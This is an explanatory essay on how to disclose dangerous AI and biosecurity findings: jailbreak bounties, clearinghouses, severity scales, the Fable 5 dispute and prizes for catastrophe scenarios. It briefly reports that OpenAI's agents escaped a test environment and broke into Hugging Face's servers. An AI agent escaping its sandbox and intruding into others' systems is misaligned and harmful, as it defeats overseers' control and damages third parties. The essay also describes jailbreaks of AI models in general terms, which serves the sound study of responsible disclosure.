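Readers who see only a hash of a finding have to trust that it works, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that it works while keeping the method secret. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, without saying which is which. Your friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time, so you would get twenty answers in a row right only about once in a million tries.

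The software version proves that the finder knows an input that makes a specific program fail in a specific way, without revealing the input. Researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, have produced such proofs for real flaws in widely used software, including Heartbleed, an already public flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Google's proof for its secret quantum algorithm was less encouraging, because the proof system also accepted false claims.

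Even a sound proof reveals the claim it proves. The finder has to name the program and the type of failure, which tells attackers where to look.

For a jailbreak, the proof would also need a definition of success that a computer can check, such as a score of eight out of ten from a particular grading program. A prompt that only fooled the grader would pass, and the proof would hide the evidence of this. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they would need the developer's help to run the calculation. A reviewer whom both sides trust could settle the matter for much less money by reading the prompt and running it a few times.

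### Tiered access

When a finding is important enough that other experts need to examine the evidence themselves, tiered access lets them do so while keeping the evidence from the general public. The best example comes from companies that make DNA to order and screen requests to avoid supplying anything dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to design variants of harmful proteins on a computer and found that the screening software failed to detect thousands of them.

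Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, both at Microsoft, then brought together people who could repair the software. One of them, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, was Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes a screening tool. The group worked confidentially until it had developed and deployed updated software, then published the study in *Science* in October 2025. The finders coordinated disclosure with several developers at once and were free to write about the work afterwards.

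Scientific journals normally expect authors to share enough for others to repeat the work, which in this case would have helped attackers. The team instead gave the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access give their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can release material more widely if it becomes less dangerous, and there is a plan to hand everything to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes.

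Of these methods, tiered access provides the strongest proof, because independent experts can repeat the work and say publicly whether it holds up. Anyone can still learn from the published paper that the screening had a gap, and each approved reader might leak the details. The tiers reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people have access and each has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking the material each month. If all 50 can see the most dangerous tier, the chance that it leaks within a year is 26 per cent. If 45 of them can do their work with a lower tier, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

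Like the bio bounties, IBBIS requires non-disclosure terms, but its terms bind the people who read the details, so the finders can publish their conclusions under their own names. The arrangement needs a host, a committee and money to run both for years. It also needed a journal willing to publish conclusions based on evidence that most of its readers can't see. A team led from Microsoft may have found one more easily than a lawyer in Melbourne with a good jailbreak would. There is also no established equivalent of IBBIS yet where that lawyer could send the jailbreak.

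## Who receives a report and who judges how serious it is

The lawyer from Melbourne could send a jailbreak to the model's developer, to a government, or to a clearinghouse, a third party that assesses findings and passes them to everyone who must act on them. The choice affects who can fix the problem and who has a reason to hide or use the jailbreak.

| Recipient | Who learns of the finding | What they can fix | Who might bury or misuse it |
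|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Its own staff | Its own models | The developer, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits |
| Clearinghouse | Its staff and everyone it notifies | Every affected model, if the developers cooperate | Anyone who leaks it, or the clearinghouse if it depends on developers for money |
| Government | Officials and any agencies they share it with | Public systems, and private ones they can regulate | Intelligence agencies that want to use it |

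### Reporting to one developer

The developer can usually fix a jailbreak fastest, but only if the report reaches someone who will act on it. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of extremely harmful answers, to the address that xAI (now SpaceXAI) gives for problems with its models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only response was automated. They also tried Google's in-product reporting, which lets users mark an answer as unsafe but has no place to describe the method that produced it.

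Personal contacts with developers are of limited help. FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Adam Gleave, tests models before release for many leading developers. In its experience, developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. They quote a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later backed away. The testimony shows that one developer cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. An understaffed safety team could also cause the silence, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

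Ignoring a report also gives a developer little legal protection, because the finder keeps a dated copy that a plaintiff could use to show the developer knew about the problem. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has more reason to avoid inviting reports than to ignore them. A law that counted fixing a problem quickly in the developer's favour would weaken the incentive to avoid reports.

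### Safe harbour

Finders also worry about lawsuits. Longpre and Appel note that developers' terms may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which red teamers often need to do. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper summarized in their article, proposes that developers promise a safe harbour from legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke their rules.

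Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says the paper also calls for protection against punitive account bans. A ban does more damage in AI than in most software research because a researcher can study a downloaded browser without the developer's permission, but needs an account or other access to test a hosted model.

Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, cites a US government survey in which 60 per cent of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a developer. Yet 92 per cent had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure, so the fear evidently doesn't stop most of them every time. The survey would have missed anyone who gave up security research because of that fear.

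Most of the researchers in the survey didn't expect money for a report, whereas the bounty hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues valued money most. The difference probably comes from whom each survey reached, since people who join bounty programs are looking for payment. Seventy per cent of the researchers expected regular updates, and those who published without the developer's agreement had often done so after communication broke down.

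In May 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws, along with code that exploited them, and claimed to have reported them to Microsoft first. The researcher also alleged that Microsoft had deleted the account used for reporting bugs. Microsoft accused the researcher of enabling crime and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, then clarified after an outcry that it would not pursue people for doing or publishing security research. If Microsoft did delete the account, it gave up its main way of influencing when the flaws became public.

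A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a finder who tries one jailbreak on five companies' models needs a safe harbour from each. No company can waive the criminal law. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, point out that someone who prompts a model into inferring nuclear secrets could face charges for receiving them, and that confirming some illegal capabilities might itself be a crime. In such cases, finders need the government as well as the developer to protect them.

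### One report for several developers

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models should be reported to all of them, but the finder usually has to arrange that. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, public bodies and flaw databases. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more, whereas posting it on X takes a minute.

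Longpre and Appel propose a standard report that every recipient would accept. The report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and say which of the developer's policies the flaw violates. For harmful outputs, it would also state how often they appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to the affected companies and agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the embargo and help settle requests for more time.

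Longpre and colleagues built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI. Someone who finds a flaw answers at least six questions, and the tool produces a report and suggests recipients, which can include developers, incident databases and CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the link to CERT/CC as a first step towards a clearinghouse for AI. But FLARE-AI launched on July 1, 2026 as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

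Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unfixed flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI therefore keeps no central copy, but every recipient still has a copy. The tool also preselects recipients based on the report, and these may include incident databases, which generally exist to make incidents public. Anyone reporting an unfixed jailbreak should therefore check the list before sending. FLARE-AI does not judge severity or negotiate an embargo, so someone else has to do both.

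Biosecurity already has a group that handles flaws shared by DNA screening tools. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes the SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 that maintains a common definition of the genetic sequences DNA suppliers should screen for. A flaw in one tool often affects others, because many flaws come from problems in public data or changes in biological understanding.

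SBRC members have joined several coordinated responses, including those to the Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins and a study led from Ben-Gurion University. The consortium now has data-sharing agreements based on cybersecurity practice, and is setting up a permanent group to connect red teams with the people who maintain the tools. Because of the agreements, whoever finds the next flaw won't have to work out whom to trust while it is still unfixed.

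The leading AI developers have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but it covers only member companies. An outsider who reports a jailbreak to one of them still depends on that company to pass it on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

### How many people to tell

Each extra recipient of a report might fix something but might also leak the finding. In an invented example, a jailbreak works on five developers' models. Each developer who hears of it fixes its own model, which avoids 10 units of harm. Each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the method before the fixes are in place, and a leak does 100 units of harm.

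| Who receives the full report | Harm avoided by fixes | Chance of a leak | Expected harm from a leak | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10 | 2% | 2 | +8 |
| All five developers | 50 | 10% | 10 | +40 |
| All five and a clearinghouse | 50 | 11% | 11 | +39 |
| All five and 15 organizations that can't fix it | 50 | 33% | 33 | +17 |

The clearinghouse adds a little risk, but it is well worth having if the finder would otherwise have told only one developer. Sending the full report to the 15 other organizations more than halves the benefit. Some of them may still need to know that the jailbreak exists, for example to watch for misuse, but a summary without the method would be enough.

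Harmful text that the finder obtained with the jailbreak should go only to reviewers who need it to judge the finding.

O'Brien and colleagues note the same trade-off in deciding how many outside researchers can test a model. Adding researchers uncovers more problems but also increases the number of people who could reveal them. They suggest rewarding researchers who disclose problems privately.

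### When a government receives the report

A dangerous capability may need a response from people who don't build AI, such as power companies or DNA suppliers. After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a clearinghouse for these findings inside the US government. A finder, who might work for the developer, would report the capability to a coordinator, which would pass the report to the agency that leads on that type of risk. The coordinator would collect only the information needed to decide where each report should go, which would limit the damage if someone stole its files.

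In one hypothetical example, a developer discovers during training that its model is much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in that infrastructure and get them fixed. A year later, an adversary attacks with a similar model and achieves very little.

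Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when they told the government about their progress on breaking encryption, but they went directly to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike large companies, an academic who made the same discovery might not know whom to contact, and O'Brien and colleagues found no clear place for such a person to report it.

Developers may also be reluctant to report problems. O'Brien and colleagues note that AI companies worry about weak security outside the company, since a leaked report could expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. One candidate to host the coordinator was the Bureau of Industry and Security, partly because of its expertise in administering export controls. Its role in export controls now looks like a drawback, because the government used them to restrict an AI model in June 2026, and a developer will hesitate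 to report problems to an office that might shut down its product.

ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a June 2 US executive order that directs agencies to create a clearinghouse for a different purpose, finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic has promised to take part. It isn't clear that someone with a jailbreak to report could use the clearinghouse.

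A government might also exploit the reports it receives. A rule that China introduced in 2021 requires that the state receive details of a software flaw within two days of a bug report, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* adds that researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available, and may never publish code that demonstrates it.

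In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) examined what happens to these reports and concluded that the rule gives China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, access to flaws it would not have received before. Cary told The World (2024) that this was like requiring US companies to report flaws to CISA and then making the CIA and NSA CISA's partners on the database. The Record reported that state-sponsored hackers go on to exploit the flaws. The ministry's access doesn't show how often this happens, because hackers may find the same flaws independently.

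If a developer takes 60 days to write a patch, the two-day rule could give an intelligence service 58 days to use the flaw. The service pays nothing for the kind of flaw that Hacking Team had to buy. The ban on early publication makes this worse, because a finder can't set a publication deadline to hurry a slow developer.

Even without such a rule, other governments face the same temptation. The NSA could have used the AI companies' cryptographic discoveries to break codes, though it publicly warned network operators. A finder can reduce the risk by telling the developer and the government at the same time, so that work on a fix starts at once, or by warning the government without revealing the method.

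### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a leading AI model went offline for almost three weeks because of a report about one jailbreak. Much of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, and much of the rest comes from unnamed sources.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Fable shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which a small group of trusted organizations use for defensive cybersecurity, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials on Thursday night and that at least five other companies also made calls. According to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026), it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic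 about the problem.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, without explaining the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for all users.

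The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a post by White House adviser David Sacks saying that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic's officials argued that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things.

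Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same software flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could do that too.

This is good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have made possible. Flaws are also easier to find again once testers know they exist, and Anthropic doesn't say how much help it gave the weaker models.

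Others agreed with Anthropic, though not all of them were independent of the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and considered the behaviour essential to defensive work. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, a claim many of them could judge from their own work.

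Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which partly supports Moussouris's warning that any attempted fix would only make the model less useful to defenders. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

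The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users regained access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The government got both a fix and these promises, so we can't tell from its decision whether it had come to agree that the jailbreak was minor.

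O'Brien and colleagues had warned two years earlier that there was no clear way to settle a disagreement over severity between a developer and its contracted evaluators. The Fable dispute involved a wider group, but it also lacked a clear way to settle the disagreement. Anthropic chose its own reviewer, and Kahn cites an Axios report that this may have made things worse because the administration regarded the reviewer, Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat". Officials would have found it harder to dismiss a reviewer they had accepted before the dispute began.

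Companies also learned from the episode that calling the White House can get a model withdrawn within a day, which might tempt one to exaggerate a flaw in a competitor's product. An independent finder probably couldn't reach the White House this way. Developers now have more reason to take reports seriously, but also to keep them from the government.

### A scale for jailbreak severity

After the dispute, Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and combine scores on four axes. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

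| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

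A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets a zero overall. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today. Every scanner already detects the flaw, so attackers would gain nothing from the jailbreak.

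The results in Amazon's report would score very low by this measure, since Anthropic says weaker models could match them. That is convenient for Anthropic, but comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure uplift.

The comparison creates a problem when several companies' models share a weakness. Suppose attackers can jailbreak five developers' models to do something that no other tool can do. Each developer could give its own jailbreak a low score on the grounds that attackers can use the other four models. But if all five fixed the weakness, attackers would lose the ability. A clearinghouse could avoid this problem by scoring the weakness once for all five models.

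If a developer used the scale to set rewards, finders could lose a lot of money by keeping a jailbreak confidential, because doing so lowers its discoverability score. This is an inference from the scale's design, and Anthropic hasn't proposed using it this way. Suppose a developer paid $2,000 per point, and discoverability was worth up to four points. A finder who kept a jailbreak confidential would earn $8,000 less than one whose jailbreak was already public, and so would a finder who had spent months on a difficult method. Scoring ease of weaponization has a similar drawback, because a finder could earn more by making the method easier for an attacker to use.

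A developer could instead use all four axes to decide how quickly to respond, and only capability gain and breadth to decide how much to pay. A jailbreak that is public and easy to use needs a faster fix, but that is no reason to pay its finder more.

### Published rubrics and appeals

Even with a good severity scale, someone has to decide who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models, often using rubrics outsiders can't see. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to underrate the severity of a successful one. If it also pays for reports by severity, a lower rating saves it money.

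They want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for a specialist in biosecurity or cybersecurity to apply. Finders could then check a decision and estimate what a finding would earn before spending weeks on it. Attackers can also learn from a rubric which harms the developer fears most, so a developer might publish the criteria but keep the most sensitive examples private.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. If ten finders a year appealed and each review cost $2,000, the total of $20,000 would be less than half of OpenAI's $50,000 award for one biological jailbreak. A small deposit, refunded if the finder wins, would discourage hopeless appeals.

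In the longer term, a clearinghouse would take over the grading, working with outside specialists and paying finders from a fund supported by the developers. If each developer paid for the findings against its own models, it would still want low grades. A fixed annual fee would remove that incentive, though a developer unhappy with its grades could threaten to leave. Government funding would reduce developers' influence over the clearinghouse but increase the government's.

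### Employees and outside evaluators

Employees often know about dangerous findings before anyone else, and outside evaluators see only what a developer shows them. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. A September letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. An evaluator with limited access can be right about what it saw and still miss something worse.

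That October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

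Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A developer needs to punish careless leaks, as the theft at Trenchant showed. But employees who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may tell evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

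OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything sensitive by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. Before an investigation starts, a developer and an evaluator could also agree on which employees may speak freely and what they must leave out. The evaluator could then report any request for information that the developer refused. Without these protections, an employee who speaks up risks a career worth far more than any bounty in this field.

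## Prizes for catastrophe scenarios

People with no inside access to an AI developer can still work out how its models might contribute to a catastrophe, and a few organizations have offered prizes for such ideas. These prizes are harder to run than jailbreak bounties because a developer can check a jailbreak by trying it, but can't fully test a catastrophe scenario without causing the catastrophe. Judges have to estimate how likely the scenario is, and two sensible judges might put the same one at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

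Judges have to read a scenario to rate it, and the scenario itself is the hazard. Fixed questions like those in a bio bounty wouldn't help, because the sponsor wants to hear about dangers it hasn't thought of. The call for entries also creates an attention hazard, because it asks hundreds of people to think about mass harm and suggests where to start.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

In late 2023 OpenAI set up a Preparedness team to study catastrophic risks from its models and launched a public contest with it. Up to ten winners would each get $25,000 in API credits, which pay for use of the company's models. OpenAI asked entrants to imagine they were malicious actors with unrestricted access to several of its models and to describe the "most unique, while still being probable" catastrophic misuse. It promised to publish novel ideas and entries, and said it would look for recruits among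 the top contenders.

Anyone could enter OpenAI's contest, which suits a search for ideas that the company's own staff would miss. A nurse, for example, may know better than any AI researcher how a hospital ward could fail. But the contest offered $25,000 of API credits, which are worth most to people who build software and are of little use to a nurse. The credits and the prospect of a job rewarded people OpenAI might hire more than the outsiders an open call can reach.

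Entrants also had poor odds of winning. OpenAI received hundreds of entries. If there were 300, the average prize per entry was about $830 in credits, and 290 people won nothing for describing a way to cause mass harm.

Asking for unusual ideas discourages people from submitting obvious ones. It also gives the largest rewards to ideas that attackers are least likely to have had already, which do the most harm if they spread. The promise to publish makes this worse because, although it attracts people who want credit, someone with a truly dangerous idea has to stay away or trust OpenAI to withhold the idea despite its promise.

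OpenAI gave entrants more room to describe the attack than the defence. Writing as an attacker, they had 120 words on the entry form plus a PDF of up to three pages, or perhaps 1,500 words. They then had 450 words to answer as a new member of the Preparedness team. OpenAI also required a direct link to the PDF, so the most detailed part of an entry could be hosted on a website that OpenAI didn't control.

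The judges graded technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of the potential damage, but not defences. OpenAI said the best entries included proofs of concept and showed what AI added to an attack. Showing what AI adds is useful, but a proof of concept also brings a scenario closer to a working attack. By contrast, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) advises people who find flaws in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards a real hazard.

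OpenAI announced ten winners and listed nine of them, each with a name and a one-line title such as "Precipitating a financial crisis in a strategically important country". That is much less than it had promised to publish, but probably about right. The title gives its author some credit, and an attacker could learn almost nothing from it. A central bank couldn't learn much from it either, so the entry could help one only if OpenAI briefed it privately.

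About 70 per cent of entrants emphasized persuasion, including online radicalization and political influence, even though OpenAI had asked for unusual ideas. Entrants presumably couldn't see each other's submissions. Persuasion was also the first risk on OpenAI's list, and people can write about it without knowing any biology or computer security. This share may therefore reflect how OpenAI worded the call more than which risks are greatest.

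OpenAI said the contest had helped it find new types of risk, but didn't say which of its tests changed as a result. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI broke up the Preparedness team in 2026 and divided its work among groups that handle areas such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says this integrates safety more closely with model development. But the contest asked for unusual scenarios, which may not fall within any one group's area.

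### Paying for tests instead

Other sponsors have paid for ways to measure a danger. In late 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute opened a bounty for tests of whether a model can do dangerous things on its own, such as copying itself across the internet. Applicants sent in a design, and those who passed got £2,000 for computing costs, then built the test with feedback from the institute. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, which implies roughly 30 to 75 hours of work.

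Applicants learned whether the institute wanted their idea, and roughly how much they would earn for finishing it, before they did most of the work. Paying by the hour can reward slow work, though the institute also considered quality. It offered to match applicants who wanted to work on similar ideas so they could work together instead of competing.

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, offered prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on a model. The contest attracted nearly 100 entries and awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, according to the center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how much good progress on it would do, and how easy it was to score.

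All eight winning benchmarks are public, and some measure a danger without adding much to it. CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 serious software flaws from a public database. BioLP-bench tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols, which honest biologists also need to do. Cybench, another winner, is a set of 40 hacking exercises that Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK have run on leading models.

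A benchmark contest is a poor way to discover an unforeseen danger, because whoever writes a test has to know what to measure. Public scores may also show attackers which model is best at hacking.

Prizes for arguments are closer to scenario prizes, but their rules don't transfer well. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a 2023 competition that awarded $225,000 to six entries about AI risk and when advanced AI might arrive. Entries had to be first published during the contest period. That rule is harmless for forecasts, but in a scenario prize it could make every entry public before a judge had read it.

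### Whether to search openly for worst cases

Biologists have long disagreed about whether anyone should look for worst cases. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, is among the most cautious. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that nobody should publicize an accessible threat to civilization without a reliable plan to neutralize it before adversaries can use it.

Esvelt's advice to someone who finds a threat depends on what defence is available. Gene drive, a way of spreading engineered genes through a wild species, is slow, easy to detect and reversible, and Esvelt, who invented one form of it, published the idea only once confident of this. If a defence is feasible but nobody has built it, the finder should help to develop it without discussing the threat publicly. If no defence is in prospect, the finder should say nothing and look for a safer way to achieve the research's goal,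 so that others have less reason to rediscover the threat.

Esvelt argues against identifying viruses that could cause pandemics, partly by estimating how many deaths this would cause and prevent. Such viruses in nature are thought to outnumber the severe natural pandemics in a typical century by more than a hundred to one, so each has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic in that time. If publicly identifying a virus creates a 1 per cent chance each year that someone will release it, about one release per virus would be expected over a century. By this reckoning, identifying the viruses would kill about a hundred people for every one it might save.

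The conclusion depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure. Esvelt calls it conservative, but nobody can measure it. At 0.01 per cent a year, the expected harm and benefit would be about equal. The interviewer in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership* raises a different objection, doubting that scientists can be confident about a new virus without any animal experiments. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* notes that scientists never resolved the controversy that began in 2012 over bird flu experiments.

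Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that openness and secrecy can both backfire. American concern about bioterrorism, for example, prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program. Their example of misplaced secrecy is from 2013, when researchers reported a botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence. The toxin was apparently a new type that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralize. Casadevall (2014) described the need to limit access as temporary, because scientists could probably develop an antitoxin fairly soon.

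Withholding the sequence also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked, contradicting the original finding. Judges who share a frightening scenario with only a few people could also overestimate the danger and take longer to discover their mistake.

Lewis and colleagues argue that the risk of sharing an idea depends largely on who the attackers are. A few sophisticated attackers will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so sharing it mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them may never think of even an easy idea on their own. AI could make sharing riskier in this second case, because if a model can help an unskilled person carry out a plan, the idea becomes a larger part of what that person lacks.

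Some of the 11 biosecurity experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* think their field is already too secretive. One thought that excessive caution currently causes bigger problems than carelessness, and that a few people had used secrets to gain influence that others couldn't challenge. Another complained that secrecy leaves the work to small groups of people with similar backgrounds. The most cautious expert, however, pointed out that the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was once among the most closely guarded secrets. 80,000 Hours chose people it trusted, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

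One critic argued that exciting stories about weapons built in a garage inspire attackers more than an honest account of the cost, the delays and the risk of getting caught. If that is right, a prize that scores entries by the scale of potential damage rewards the kind of story that inspires attackers. Judges could give more credit for explaining what would stop an attack.

The two sides drew opposite lessons from an experiment in which scientists built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, objected that news coverage had explained the work's implications to people who would never have made the connection. One of 80,000 Hours' experts publicized the risk on purpose, because governments had solutions and weren't paying attention. They seem to disagree mainly about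 whether publicity would prompt governments to act sooner than attackers.

There is more agreement about warnings that come with a defence. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), which Esvelt co-wrote, describes two worst-case pandemics. In one, essential workers die or stay at home for fear of infection, and food and power supplies fail. The missing defence is protective equipment those workers can rely on, which a government can start buying without knowing which virus might cause the pandemic.

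A warning can also work without a technical defence if the people who might cause the harm don't want to cause it. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) describes a paper by 38 scientists in nine countries on the dangers of mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror images of life's normal molecules. Nobody will be able to make them for at least a decade, but some scientists had begun early work towards making them. Those scientists could change course once they knew of the danger, which a malicious attacker can't be expected to do.

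### How RAND decides what to disclose

Researchers at RAND's Meselson Center sometimes produce dangerous information, and their *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* sets out how to handle it. Before a project is approved, its lead researcher fills in a form, typically in less than half an hour. If the researcher expects no information hazard, and the centre's leaders agree, the remaining questions about hazards don't apply. Otherwise, the researcher describes the information, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be and how to reduce the risk. The researcher also lists the benefits the world would lose if the work didn't go ahead.

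If the leaders approve the project, the researcher fills in a longer form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. It includes estimates of how likely various harms are, and questions about whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it. The researcher fills in both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

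RAND then turns the answers into a recommendation in five steps:

1. Score each relevant answer from 1 to 5, for likelihood or for consequences.
2. Average the likelihood scores and the consequence scores separately.
3. Convert each average into an "anchored" score.
4. Find the two anchored scores on a five-by-five grid, which gives a risk group.
5. Look up the recommendation for that group.

| Risk group | Do the research? | Release the results? |
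|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate | Yes | Yes, without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Yes | Only to selected people who need to know |
| Critical | No | Nothing to release |

In RAND's example, a study with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2 falls in the intermediate group. The leaders use the grid to help them decide, but they also weigh the benefits and the researcher's written answers.

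RAND warns that the grid works badly for unlikely disasters, because probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can receive the same score. For a disaster that would kill a million people, expected deaths are 100 at the lower probability and 10,000 at the higher. RAND recommends more careful judgement for such cases, perhaps including a direct calculation of expected harm. Most catastrophe scenarios are unlikely disasters, so a prize's judges would be using the grid where it is least reliable.

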